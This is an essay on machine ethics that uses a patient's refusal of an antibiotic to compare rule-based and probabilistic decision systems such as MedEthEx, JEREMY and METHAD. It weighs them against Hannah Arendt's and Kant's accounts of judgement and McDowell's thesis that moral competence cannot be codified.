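# Moral judgement in machines: rules, probabilities and Arendt's account of judging

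## What it would mean for a decision system to judge

Researchers in machine ethics draw on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build systems that can take moral considerations into account in their decisions. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) counted 48 such systems that had been built or described in enough detail to build. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a system that gives the right answer has made a moral judgement or only produced the result that a judgement would have produced. Hannah Arendt, the twentieth-century political theorist, is relevant to this dispute because she asked what people do when they judge, and did not treat a correct result as the whole of judging.

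A man is in hospital with an infection that will probably kill him if untreated. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses the drug because a friend of his died after taking it. He is an adult and competent to decide. His doctor can accept the refusal as final, or she can talk to him again and try to change his mind. She cannot force the drug on him, because the law protects an informed refusal by a patient with full decisional capacity (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*). A decision system is a program whose output settles or recommends what someone does in a case. Here it has to advise the doctor whether to try to change the man's mind or accept his refusal.

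The case is adapted from *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, where Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. They hold that the doctor should accept the refusal, even though the patient will probably die, because the decision is fully his own. A friend's death is harder to assess as a reason. Perhaps the friend had an allergy, and the patient is drawing a sensible lesson from the only evidence he has. Perhaps the infection killed the friend because the drug came too late. Or the patient may know that the drug is safe but be too frightened to swallow it. The doctor does not know which of these is true, and the system will not know either unless somebody asks the patient.

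In this story, "judgement" can mean the verdict, here "press him again" or "accept". A verdict is right or wrong however anyone reached it, so a coin toss could produce the right one. "Judgement" can also mean the activity of reaching the verdict: asking about the friend, wondering whether fear has taken over, imagining how a second conversation would feel from the bed. Someone can do this well and still reach the wrong verdict, for instance if the laboratory mixed up the samples. Kant divided the activity into determining judgement, which brings a case under a rule one already has, and reflecting judgement, which deals with a case for which one has no rule. Arendt was most interested in reflecting judgement.

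Finally, people speak of judgement as something that belongs to whoever judges, as when the nurses trust one consultant's judgement and not another's. They mean partly a faculty, which is an ability shown over many cases, and partly standing, which is being someone whose verdict counts in the case at hand and who can answer for it afterwards. Someone can have one without the other. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, imagines a robot that is competent to choose a woman's next meal, and remarks that she would still, with good reason, want to choose it herself.

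People often talk past one another because "judgement" can mean a verdict, the faculty of judging or the standing to judge. If an engineer shows that a program agrees with ethicists in case after case, that is evidence about the program's verdicts. It does not by itself refute a philosopher who denies that any machine has judgement, since she usually means the faculty or the standing.

### From the case to an output

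A rule-based system derives its output from explicit written principles. A user describes the case in the terms the rules use, the program checks which rules apply, and the output follows by logic. Meier and colleagues give a simple example: if a patient is fully capable of consent and has come of age, doctors should follow his treatment preferences. The man with the infection meets both conditions, so the output is to accept.

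MedEthEx, the program that Anderson and colleagues built for dilemmas of this type, uses a more demanding rule, which it derived from ethicists' answers to sample cases. Under this rule, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or forfeit a large improvement in the patient's life. They define a fully autonomous decision as one based on a sufficient understanding of the illness and of what will happen without treatment. The decision must also be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

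The program represents each available action by a row of scores between −2 and +2, one for each duty involved. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on preventing harm and −2 on doing good, since the man will probably die of something curable. On respect for autonomy, it scores +2 if the doctor believes that the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she believes that it is not. The friend's death matters here because it bears on that judgement. Pressing him scores +2 on preventing harm, +2 on doing good and −1 on autonomy. The rule yields "accept" if accepting scores +2 on autonomy and "try again" if it scores +1, so nearly all the difficulty of the case lies in choosing that score. The program's interface presents questions to help the doctor choose it, but she must supply the answers.

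Other rule-based systems have the same feature. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) observe in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that builders can put a general guideline or concept into such a system only by reducing it to one interpretation, preferably a clear one. But anyone can read the system's principles, and its builders can verify its behaviour before a hospital uses it, at least in a limited domain where they can foresee the kinds of case that will come up. These are considerable advantages when the output may affect whether a patient lives.

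A probabilistic model starts from data instead of principles. Its builders usually fit it to examples, such as the records of several thousand earlier patients, and it then assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, labels or next words. For this patient it might give a probability of 0.9 that he dies without the drug, 0.01 that the drug causes a severe reaction, and 0.3 that his refusal rests on a mistake he would correct if someone explained it to him. (The figures are invented.) Even if all these probabilities were right, the doctor would still have to decide what to do.

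To get from a probability to a decision, someone has to add an instruction for acting on it. The simplest is a threshold: press him if the probability of a mistake is above 0.5, otherwise accept. But why 0.5? A loss function, which puts a number on how bad each kind of error would be, gives a way of answering. Let *p* be the probability that the refusal rests on a mistake. Let *A* be the loss if the doctor accepts a mistaken refusal, so that a man dies of a misunderstanding, and let *B* be the loss if she presses a man who had properly made up his mind, which costs him some distress and perhaps his trust in her. Suppose that the correct choice costs nothing. Accepting then has an expected loss of *p* × *A*, and pressing has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Pressing is the better choice whenever

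*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If wrongly accepting a refusal is as bad as wrongly pressing the patient, the threshold is 0.5, and the doctor accepts the refusal of a patient with *p* = 0.3. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1, and the doctor tries again to persuade the same patient, even though the model's estimate hasn't changed. Someone chose that ratio, which isn't in any patient record, and the choice is a moral one even if that person thought of it as tuning.

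Choices of this sort are easy to see in JEREMY, an earlier program by Anderson and colleagues named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user enters how pleasurable or displeasurable each action would be for each person it affects, and how likely that is. JEREMY converts "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not very likely" into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, multiplies by a value between +2 and −2, adds up the results for each action and presents the action with the highest total. Suppose the doctor enters that accepting the refusal is very likely to be very displeasurable for the patient (0.8 × −2 = −1.6) and that pressing him is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable (0.5 × 2 = 1). JEREMY then presents pressing him as the better action. The programmers chose the 0.8, and "almost certain" gets the same value as "very likely". The patient's refusal has no entry of its own in the sum, so it can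 count only as far as overriding his wishes would displease him.

METHAD, the clinical adviser that Meier and colleagues built, outputs a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means strong opposition to a treatment and 1 means strong support. The value looks like a probability, but an output of 0.7 is a fairly firm recommendation and does not mean that the treatment has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, do calculate probabilities, but only for the next word of a text, so a verdict on the patient comes as prose, with no score for autonomy that the doctor could look up and dispute.

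### Kinds of ethical machine

Many machines have moral effects but are not plausible candidates for judging anything. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted them into four kinds in a 2006 paper and restated the scheme in 2007. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a computerized watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually to do with safety, built into its design. Examples are a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and a device that warns a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a resolution that fits the facts when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, of which a normal adult is the standard example, makes ethical judgements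 (verdicts, in the terms used above) across a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has the features usually attributed to human agents, including consciousness, intentionality and free will.

The wall clock the nurse uses to time the patient's doses is an ethical impact agent, and an infusion pump that blocks a lethal setting is an implicit ethical agent. The program that advises on the patient's refusal is meant to be an explicit one. Moor thought explicit agents were the right target for research because they would be interesting and useful without being so sophisticated that they might never exist. He describes them as acting from ethics and not merely according to it. But he also writes that an explicit agent will have general principles, "or at least act as if it had" them, which is a broad qualification. The two sides disagree largely about whether having principles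 differs from acting as if one had them, and whether the difference matters.

The scheme has other weaknesses. As Tolmeijer and colleagues complain, Moor never defines a moral agent, so it is debatable whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents. The roboticist Alan Winfield accepts the categories but warns that they are not evenly spaced. In *how ethical is your ethical robot*, he describes the step from ethical impact to implicit agents as small, the step to explicit agents as much bigger, and the gap between explicit and full agents as a "huge gulf". He thinks full agents would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

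Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2008), placed machines on two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine can do by itself) and sensitivity to moral considerations. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's examples of the low end. A hammer has neither autonomy nor sensitivity. A thermostat has a little of both, since it registers the temperature and can turn on a furnace, though nothing it registers is moral. Machines have operational morality when their designers and users entirely control their moral significance. Machines with functional morality can themselves assess and respond to some moral challenges. Full moral agency would require complete autonomy in moral decisions.

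These levels do not correspond exactly to Moor's kinds. An autopilot has some functional morality for Wallach and Allen, but on Moor's scheme it is only an implicit ethical agent, and Tolmeijer and colleagues use it as their example of one. This is probably because Wallach and Allen give credit for autonomy, which an autopilot has a lot of, while Moor looks for ethical knowledge that the machine uses in deciding. The adviser on the ward is the reverse case, since it takes in a good deal of moral information but only makes a recommendation to a doctor, who may ignore it.

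### Three questions in place of one

Both schemes define their highest level by several properties at once. Moor's full agent has wide-ranging competence, the ability to give reasons, consciousness and free will, so we can know that a program is not a full agent without knowing which of these it lacks. It helps to ask three narrower questions: can the system represent conflicting considerations, can it reach good verdicts, and does it judge?

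Inspecting the program goes a long way towards answering the question about representation. MedEthEx records harm, benefit and autonomy separately, so conflicts between them are visible, whereas JEREMY adds everything into one total that hides them. Some will object that a +1 represents the patient's autonomy only to the doctor who reads it, and that the program handles it like any other number. This objection is serious, but it depends on a view of what understanding requires, and it doesn't change the difference between the two programs.

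Testing whether a machine reaches good verdicts requires a standard. Moor suggests comparing a robot's decisions with human opinion about what it should do or, better, asking it to justify its decisions and assessing the justifications. If they were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would consider its competence established by induction, but only for that area of decisions. Anderson and colleagues use the consensus of ethicists as their standard, and acknowledge that their method can learn a principle only to the extent that the experts agree. For the patient whose friend died, the experts would have to agree both on the rule and on whether this particular fear makes his refusal less than fully his own.

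The answer to one of these questions can be yes when the answer to the other is no. The dilemma that MedEthEx handles has only 18 possible cases, as its builders score them, so a printed list of 18 correct answers would give the right verdict every time without representing any conflict. A program could also represent harm, benefit and autonomy accurately but weigh them badly.

People who agree about everything the program does can still disagree about whether it judges, so that question is harder to settle. If judging is whatever leads reliably from the relevant considerations to an acceptable verdict, a system that passes on representation and on verdicts has met nearly all the requirements. A stricter view also requires someone who could have stopped to doubt the rule, or who has to live with having given the advice, and improving the system's scores will not meet that requirement. The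 difficulty with the stricter view is that it applies to people as well. A tired doctor who accepts the man's refusal because the hospital protocol requires it, without thinking about the dead friend, may well have reached the right verdict, but on this view she has not judged either.

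## Arendt on judgement

Arendt worked out much of her view of judgement from the case of Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer who followed the rules he was given in organising the transport of Jews to the death camps. She went to Jerusalem in 1961 to report on his trial, and her report appeared in 1963, first in the *New Yorker* and then as the book *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. The work led her to ask, for the rest of her life, how people can tell right from wrong when the law and nearly everybody around them have it wrong.

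Arendt did not live to finish her answer. Her last work, *The Life of the Mind*, was to have volumes on thinking, willing and judging. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking and Transcendence* (2014), her encounter with Eichmann first moved her to write it. She died in December 1975, less than a week after drafting the volume on willing. The sheet in her typewriter had only the heading "Judging" and two epigraphs.

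*Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy* (Arendt, 1982) is the closest thing to the missing volume. It contains her notes for a course she gave in New York in 1970. The political theorist Ronald Beiner edited them after her death and added a long essay. Readers have to piece together the rest of her account from *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, the essays "The Crisis in Culture", "Truth and Politics" and "Thinking and Moral Considerations", and a 1965 lecture course, "Some Questions of Moral Philosophy". These texts aren't always consistent, so any single theory of judgement attributed to her is partly someone else's reconstruction.

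### Kant's two kinds of judgement

For Kant, judgement is the ability to think about a particular thing by connecting it with something general. A hospital lawyer who applies the rule on informed refusal to the man with the infection is making a determining judgement, because she already has the general rule. Even this takes some talent. Kant thought that people could practise judgement but not be taught it, and that many learned people lacked it.

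In reflecting judgement one still has to find the general part, and Kant's main example is beauty. Someone who calls a rose beautiful is not applying a rule about flowers of that species, but she is claiming more than that she likes it. Nobody needs to agree with her when she says she likes oysters, and nobody can argue her out of it. But she expects other people to see that the rose is beautiful, and she can point things out to persuade them, though she can't prove it.

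Arendt took this kind of judging, in which a person judges a rose without applying a rule, as her model for moral and political judgement. She did so partly for a historical reason. In a 1953 essay she wrote that totalitarian governments had committed crimes for which inherited moral standards were no use. Precepts that had seemed basic to Western civilisation turned out to be as easy to exchange as table manners. In those circumstances a person who could judge only by applying a rule would be helpless, or would apply whatever rule the new government supplied.

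She also thought that judgements of taste make the same kind of claim as political judgements. Anyone who understands that two and two are four has to accept it, whereas someone who makes a judgement of taste can only "woo" the agreement of others. In her view, citizens do the same when they argue about what to do. Taste also depends on company. Kant remarks that a man alone on a desert island would decorate neither his hut nor himself.

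Kant would not have accepted this use of his theory. He had once planned a "Critique of Moral Taste", but by the time he wrote the *Critique of Judgment* he had assigned questions of right and wrong to reason, whose commands hold whether or not anybody discusses them. Arendt says so plainly in the lectures. Wester (2018), in *Reading Kant against Himself*, traces her political interpretation to a first sketch in her notebooks, and his title fairly describes her approach. She can't rely on Kant's authority for the claim that "this is wrong" works like "this is beautiful", so she has to support it with her own account of what people do when they judge.

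### Thoughtlessness and the two-in-one

At Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem, Arendt was struck by how ordinary he seemed and how completely he depended on stock phrases. She had expected a monster, or at least a fanatic. During the investigation, a police officer who was a Jew from Germany questioned Eichmann for months. Eichmann explained to him again and again why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel in the SS and why this was not his fault. He seemed to have no idea how this would sound to the officer.

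Arendt called Eichmann's failing thoughtlessness, and insisted that it was different from stupidity. Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann, and Thoughtlessness* describes her thesis as paradoxical, since on her account thoughtlessness alone disposed him to become one of the greatest criminals of his time. He could follow complicated instructions and run a transport system across a continent at war. He told the court that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy, and gave a roughly correct version of the categorical imperative, the command to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone. In practice, Arendt thought, he had made the principle of his own will the same as that of the law, and the law came from Hitler. She observes in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that under this law the voice of conscience was supposed to tell everybody to kill. Eichmann could apply a rule to cases, but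 he never asked whether he should be applying that rule.

The phrase "the banality of evil" is less of a theory than its fame suggests. The legal philosopher David Luban notes that it occurs only once in the text of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, and that Arendt warned readers that the lesson of the trial was neither an explanation of the phenomenon nor a theory of it. Formosa writes in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises* that Arendt had already described thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon before the trial, in *The Human Condition* (1958), and that Eichmann seemed terrifyingly normal to her because he shared this trait with so many people.

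In "Thinking and Moral Considerations" (1971), Arendt separates thinking from knowing and from solving problems. For her, thinking is going over what something means, and it need not produce a result. Her example of a thinker is Socrates, who asked people what courage or piety was, showed them that their answers did not work, and usually had no better answer himself.

Plato described thinking as a silent dialogue of the soul with itself, and Arendt calls it the two-in-one. When I think, I both ask the questions and answer them. From this she derives the one moral proposition that she believes thinking can supply, Socrates' claim that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it. *Truth and Politics* argues that whoever thinks has a partner inside himself, whom he can never get away from as he could from a bad neighbour. If he commits a murder, he will have to live with a murderer, and he can't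 talk freely with someone he cannot bear to be with. He would therefore do better to be at odds with the whole world than with himself. On this account, conscience is the expectation of having to face oneself later.

This explained why, as Arendt had noticed, the Germans who refused to take part in the crimes were not always the people with the firmest principles. Many of them, she thought, had asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards and found that they couldn't. The argument cannot influence someone who never starts this conversation with himself, and she understood Eichmann as such a person.

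Thinking also has a less direct effect, which is to loosen the hold of rules that people have stopped noticing and so free them to look at the case. A doctor who stops to wonder what "autonomous" means is no nearer to a decision, but she may now see that the man's fear of the drug is odder than the form allows for. Arendt calls judging the by-product of this liberating effect. The two activities remain distinct, since thinking deals with generalities and judging always concerns some particular thing.

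Arendt did not claim that thinking makes people good. She conceded that some of Socrates' companions learned from him only that conventional rules were groundless, and behaved accordingly. The most awkward example is her own teacher, Martin Heidegger, one of the most admired thinkers of the twentieth century, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. At most, then, thinking removes one obstacle to judging well.

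### Other people's standpoints

The inner dialogue is with oneself, while judging also takes in other people's standpoints, through what Kant called an enlarged mentality. Arendt says that we form an opinion by considering a question from the standpoints of people who are absent. The more of them we consider, and the better we imagine how we would feel and think in their place, the more valid our conclusion will be. Elsewhere she calls this training one's imagination to go visiting.

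Arendt distinguishes visiting from empathy, because the visitor doesn't take over what the other person feels. If the doctor on the ward absorbed her patient's terror of the antibiotic, she would just be frightened too. Arendt also distinguishes visiting from counting opinions. If the doctor asked the nurses and sided with the majority, she would learn only what the nurses think. The doctor has to imagine what she, with her own knowledge, would think of the drug if she were in the patient's position and a friend of hers had died after taking it. Then she has to do the same for his family, and perhaps for the nurse who will look after him if he keeps refusing. She must also set aside her own interests, including her interest in not being sued.

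In an unpublished lecture quoted by Beiner, Arendt looks at a slum dwelling and imagines how she would feel if she had to live there. She says her judgement need not match that of the inhabitants, because time and hopelessness may have dulled them to the outrage of their condition. Enlarged mentality is therefore different from deferring to people. It also carries a risk, because an imagined slum-dweller can't tell the visitor that she has misunderstood the place. Kant had said that one compares one's judgement with the possible judgements of others and need not collect their actual ones. But Arendt also agrees with him that thought goes wrong without a public to test it. In a letter she quotes, Kant says that he weaves reasonable objections into his judgements and lets them overturn his most cherished beliefs. So the doctor's act of imagination should come before the second conversation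 with her patient and cannot replace it.

For Arendt, common sense makes it possible to judge from other standpoints. She uses the term to mean Kant's *sensus communis* rather than common knowledge. It is an extra sense that fits people into a community and lets them expect that others could share what they feel. She explains it by asking why philosophers named judgement after taste, one of the most private senses, and not after sight. She answers that taste, like smell, discriminates at once, so a thing pleases or displeases before anyone has thought about it. Judgement needs both that immediacy and some distance.

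The distance comes in two steps. First, imagination brings back something that is no longer present, so that it can still affect the person without overwhelming her. Then she reflects on her own reaction and can approve or disapprove of it. Kant's example is a poor but decent man who is glad to inherit from his loving but stingy father, and on reflection dislikes his own gladness. Arendt's test for whether to approve of a feeling is whether one could communicate it to others. Few people would be eager to announce their joy at a father's death, whereas a widow need not hide her grief for a good husband.

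Judgements that people reach in this way are more than reports of a private liking, but they do not bind everyone as arithmetic does. In "The Crisis in Culture" Arendt limits their validity to the people in whose place the judge has put himself. If the doctor has considered the case only from her own standpoint and the patient's, her verdict has some validity for the two of them, but none yet for the dead friend's sister, who saw what happened after he took the drug. The doctor can extend its validity by considering the sister's standpoint as well, but she may then have to change the verdict.

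A judge who has no rule still needs something to compare the case with. Arendt thinks the better of Kant's solutions is exemplary validity, in which a particular person or event serves as the standard. An ancient Greek who called a man brave had Achilles in the back of his mind, and someone who calls a person good may be thinking of St Francis. The example remains particular but shows something general that nobody could otherwise define. It works only for people who know it. "Bonapartism", for instance, means very little to people who don't share the memory of Napoleon.

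People therefore choose their standards partly by choosing their company, dead or alive, real or fictional. In her 1966 Chicago lectures, Arendt imagines someone who says he would like Bluebeard, the wife-murderer of the fairy tale, for company. She thinks all we could do is make sure he never comes near us. She is more afraid of the many people who would say that any company would do.

### Four conditions

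Arendt never drew up a list of requirements for judging. The following four are a reconstruction from the texts above:

1. The judge meets the case without a ready rule that settles it.
2. She considers it from the standpoints of others.
3. She can examine her own view in inner dialogue.
4. She answers for the judgement before others.

The requirement about rules comes from reflecting judgement, and the one about standpoints from enlarged mentality. Inner dialogue is what Arendt calls the two-in-one, and it is close to a maxim of Kant's that she cites, to be in agreement with oneself. One source for answering before others is her reading of the Greeks. Athenian citizens demanded accounts from their politicians on financial and political matters, and she thinks philosophy began when people made the same demand of one another's opinions. To give an account in this sense is to explain how one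 came to an opinion and for what reasons, without having to prove it.

After publishing her book on Eichmann, Arendt had to defend the practice of judging. The historian Gershom Scholem wrote to her that he did not presume to judge the Jewish elders who had dealt with the Nazis, because he had not been there. She replied that people would come to terms with that past only if they began to judge it. She wrote elsewhere that if only those present could judge, courts and the writing of history would be impossible. Her position can sound harsh, but it also means that people who judge must expect the same from others.

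Read strictly, the condition about rules would exclude most of what people ordinarily call moral judgement. Doctors, parents and magistrates work with rules all day, and it would be strange if they judged only when no rule applied. Beiner suggests a milder reading. He says that nobody can judge a particular without placing it under some general description, and that the danger begins when these descriptions become habits that stop people from seeing the particular case. On this reading, a doctor can apply the rule on informed refusal and still be judging, provided that she would have noticed if it did not fit. This is more plausible but harder to check, because it depends on what she would have done in a case that did not arise.

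A person working alone can meet three of the four conditions, but the last requires other people who are entitled to ask her for reasons. Being human is not one of the conditions, although Arendt took it for granted that only human beings judge.

### Habermas and the missing criterion

Suppose that two doctors imagine the case from every standpoint they can think of, examine themselves honestly and are ready to give their reasons, but one decides to press the patient and the other to accept his refusal. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that nothing in Arendt's account could show either of them to be mistaken. In a 1977 essay on her concept of power, he complained that she saw a "yawning abyss" between knowledge and opinion that no argument could close. He argued that she had no criterion for telling valid practical judgements from merely persuasive ones, because she denied that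 such judgements can be true. Habermas himself holds that people can argue rationally about practical questions. On his view, a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in a discussion undistorted by force or deception.

Beiner also argues that if judging involves no knowledge, it becomes hard to say what is wrong with an uninformed judgement, or why some people are better qualified to judge than others. For example, a doctor might vividly imagine her patient's fear but know nothing about the infection.

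Arendt can answer part of this, because she thought that facts constrain opinion. She repeats a story about Clemenceau, the French leader in the First World War, who said he didn't know what future historians would make of the question of guilt for the war, but they would certainly not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Opinions may differ widely and still be legitimate as long as they respect the facts. The doctor who knows nothing about the infection therefore judges badly by Arendt's standards. She also thought that a judgement is better the more impartial it is, and that it becomes more impartial as the judge takes more standpoints into account.

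Arendt did not think a firmer standard for judgement would help. At a conference in Toronto in 1972, the philosopher Hans Jonas told her that shared judgements were not enough, since people can share judgements "to our perdition", and that such judgements had to rest on some idea of what man ought to be. Arendt asked who would recognise such an ultimate standard, and by what further rules. She said she had seen that under totalitarian rule the people most firmly attached to the old values were the first to exchange them for a new set, because they were used to having a set of values to hold on to.

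That is a good argument against trusting people because they have firm standards, but it doesn't show that there are no standards or that a judgement can do without them. Counting standpoints also doesn't settle which ones deserve weight. A German official in 1942 who considered the views of all his colleagues would have enlarged his mentality in one sense, and might have been more confident and no less wrong. Arendt would rightly say that he had left out the people on the deportation trains. But Habermas has found a real gap in her account, because visiting more standpoints doesn't itself show why those people must be included.

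### Was Eichmann thoughtless?

Historical evidence now counts against Arendt's portrait of Eichmann. In a 2004 biography, the historian David Cesarani argued that Eichmann had absorbed Nazi antisemitism and become a willing and resourceful organiser of genocide rather than a mere functionary. He also noted that Arendt had attended only part of the trial. Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher and historian, went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011). She drew on Eichmann's notes from hiding in Argentina and on his conversations there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS, and a circle of sympathisers. Among these friends, Eichmann was proud of his work and said he would have been satisfied if all 10.3 million Jews in the Nazis' count had been killed. At his trial, he was largely playing the part of a colourless clerk.

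Arendt's defenders answer that thoughtlessness never meant a lack of convictions. A fanatic can be thoughtless in her sense if he has never examined his convictions and can't see anything from the point of view of the people they condemn. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she described ideology as a way of deducing everything from a single premise, so that its followers don't need to think. Eichmann, as he spoke in the Argentine conversations, could fit her description of these followers rather well.

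This reply works, but if the empty careerist and the committed antisemite are both thoughtless, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a criminal had been thinking. Arendt also made a more definite claim, that Eichmann had no motives at all apart from his diligence in seeking promotion, and that now looks false. Luban's observation that she offered no theory of the banality of evil helps a little, since a theory of judgement can be right even if one example of it is wrong. What she says about the two-in-one and about imagining other standpoints doesn't depend on Eichmann's diaries. But she has lost her best evidence that a failure to think was enough, without hatred, to produce crimes on that scale, so that claim needs other support.

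### Actor and spectator

Kant admired the French Revolution and was moved by the onlookers across Europe, who sympathised with the revolutionaries at some risk and with nothing to gain. He saw their sympathy as a sign of the moral character of mankind. Yet he also held that rebellion is always unjust, so he could never have told anyone to join in. Arendt points out that the principle on which he judged the Revolution clashed with the principle on which he thought people should act. In her lectures she sides largely with the spectator, who can see the whole play, whereas an actor knows only his own part. She adds that the spectator's general standpoint does not tell anyone how to act.

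Beiner thinks Arendt ended up with two theories of judgement. In her essays of the 1960s, the person who judges is a citizen deciding with others what to do. From about 1971, it is the historian or the blind poet, who looks back on what others have done and keeps it from being forgotten. If the later theory is the real one, it offers little to a doctor who must decide by this evening. That would also be strange given how much her thinking owed to Eichmann, since the Germans who refused to take part had to judge at the time.

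The lectures contain some material for a reply. Arendt says that every actor is also a critic and spectator, because someone who couldn't see his own deed as others would see it could not make himself understood. She also follows Kant in imagining an original compact of all mankind, and says that actor and spectator become one when this idea guides both how people act and how they judge. In "Thinking and Moral Considerations", which belongs to the later phase on Beiner's dating, she notes that when everyone else is swept along, refusing to join in is conspicuous and so becomes a kind of action.

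These remarks suggest that the same ability can work both before and after an act. The doctor can look at the conversation she is about to have as a fair-minded onlooker would see it. This may well stop her from bullying a frightened man, but she won't learn from it how to open the conversation or whether to wait until his fever drops. Those decisions take practical experience, which Beiner finds missing from Kant's account and would look for in Aristotle.

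### Moral or only political

Arendt may not have meant her account to cover morality at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt* lists her separation of morality from politics among the reasons critics of liberalism have claimed her as an ally. Morality, in her strict sense, concerns whether I could live with myself if I did something, while politics concerns the world that people share. Arendt says that the Socratic maxim that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it compels anyone who thinks, but is not true at all for a citizen. A community that seriously lived by it would leave the wicked free to do as they pleased. In "The Crisis in Culture" she adds that when people judge the world by taste, the moral interests of the self are not involved.

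The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued in a 1988 essay that this separation cannot hold. To think from the standpoint of everyone else, one must already regard everyone as a person whose standpoint counts, and that is a moral principle, close to what Kant called respect. She therefore reads enlarged mentality as a procedure for testing whether a judgement is valid between people, and as the moral foundation that Arendt's politics needs but does not acknowledge. Her reading would also fill the gap that Habermas found, because the people on the trains must be included if they are owed the same respect as everyone else.

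Benhabib wants Arendt's imagined dialogue to become, as far as possible, a real one in which people speak for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Arendt's admiration for the few who judged alone, against the unanimous opinion of those around them. A real discussion with their neighbours would have gone against them. Benhabib could answer that a discussion that excluded the victims was never a fair test.

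Arendt's usage gives Benhabib some support. Arendt regularly puts "this is wrong" beside "this is beautiful" as examples of what the faculty of judging produces, and she says the few who resisted could still tell right from wrong. On a purely political reading, a conversation at one man's bedside would fall outside the theory, because it concerns nobody's public life. That limit would be odd, because Arendt developed her account partly to explain how people with no public to appeal to could judge for themselves.

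## Whether judgement can be put into rules

Kant argued against the idea that people judge without a rule only because nobody has yet written a good enough one, an objection an engineer may raise to Arendt's starting point. His argument applies even to determining judgement, where the person already has the rule.

He gives it in a few sentences of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Step by step, it runs:

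1. A rule is general and a case is particular, so a person who knows the rule still has to decide whether this case falls under it.
2. Deciding this takes judgement.
3. If judgement consisted only of following rules, she would need a second rule for deciding when the first one applies.
4. The second rule is general too, so she would have to decide whether the case falls under that.
5. She would then need a third rule, and so on without end.

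People can apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another. One of Kant's examples of someone who lacks this ability is a physician who knows many excellent medical rules but still makes mistakes when he applies them.

The doctor on the ward would soon see what Kant meant. She must accept a refusal if the patient has full decisional capacity. Suppose the hospital's guideline is that a patient has capacity if he can understand, remember and weigh what she tells him. She then has to decide whether a man who listens politely and goes back to talking about his dead friend is weighing the facts. A longer guideline might add that overwhelming fear prevents weighing, but she would have to decide whether his fear is overwhelming. Each guideline may help her, but she still has to judge whether he meets it.

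Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains a more unsettling version of the problem, which McDowell (1979) takes up in *Virtue and Reason*. A pupil has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on the instruction "add 2". After 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, and nobody can get him to admit a mistake. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule his teacher meant and a rule for adding 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may take the explanation in an unexpected way too. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, conclude that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and that clever machines will make this dangerous. They repeat the example of a machine meant to make people happy, which might work out that the most efficient method is to paralyse everyone's face into a smile.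 Its builders could define happiness more strictly, but that definition would also be open to interpretation.

Yet a pocket calculator adds 2 to 1000 and gets 1002 every time. It doesn't need a rule for applying the rule, because its circuits are built to add. So the regress doesn't show that machines can't apply rules, since it ends in the circuits much as it ends in training and habit in people. But the circuits work on entries such as "capacity: yes", and someone has to decide whether this frightened man has capacity. With MedEthEx, the doctor decides this when she enters +1 or +2 for autonomy. Kant's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that such a system does all the judging in a case. It leaves open whether some other program could listen to the man and make the entry itself.

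### Practical wisdom and uncodifiability

Aristotle thought that practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, came from experience. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can be brilliant at geometry but can't be practically wise, because they haven't met enough particular cases. He also says that general statements about how to act hold only for the most part, and he compares a good ruling on an unusual case to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. Practical wisdom also differs from technical skill (*techne*), which the newsletter Unpopular Front explains as a set of procedures or fixed rules for producing things. Unpopular Front says that AI may have technical skill but can't have practical wisdom.

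The philosopher John McDowell turned Aristotle's remark about generalisations into the thesis of uncodifiability, that no finite set of rules captures what a morally competent person knows. His example is kindness. A kind person notices other people's feelings, but if she did nothing except spare them she would often act wrongly, since what matters may be somebody's right to something. Kindness therefore includes a sense of fairness and, by the same argument, the other virtues. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complicated sensitivity, more like perception than like knowing a list of principles. However subtly someone codified it, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

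McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always decides by weighing reasons against each other. When a brave woman goes back for a wounded friend, the danger is for the moment no reason to leave, rather than a reason that is slightly outweighed. McDowell says that the reason for going back has silenced it. Similarly, a good doctor at the bedside might give no weight to the chance that the family will sue, although she can properly think about lawsuits when she chooses her insurance. A program could score that risk at zero, but its builders would have to specify when it should.

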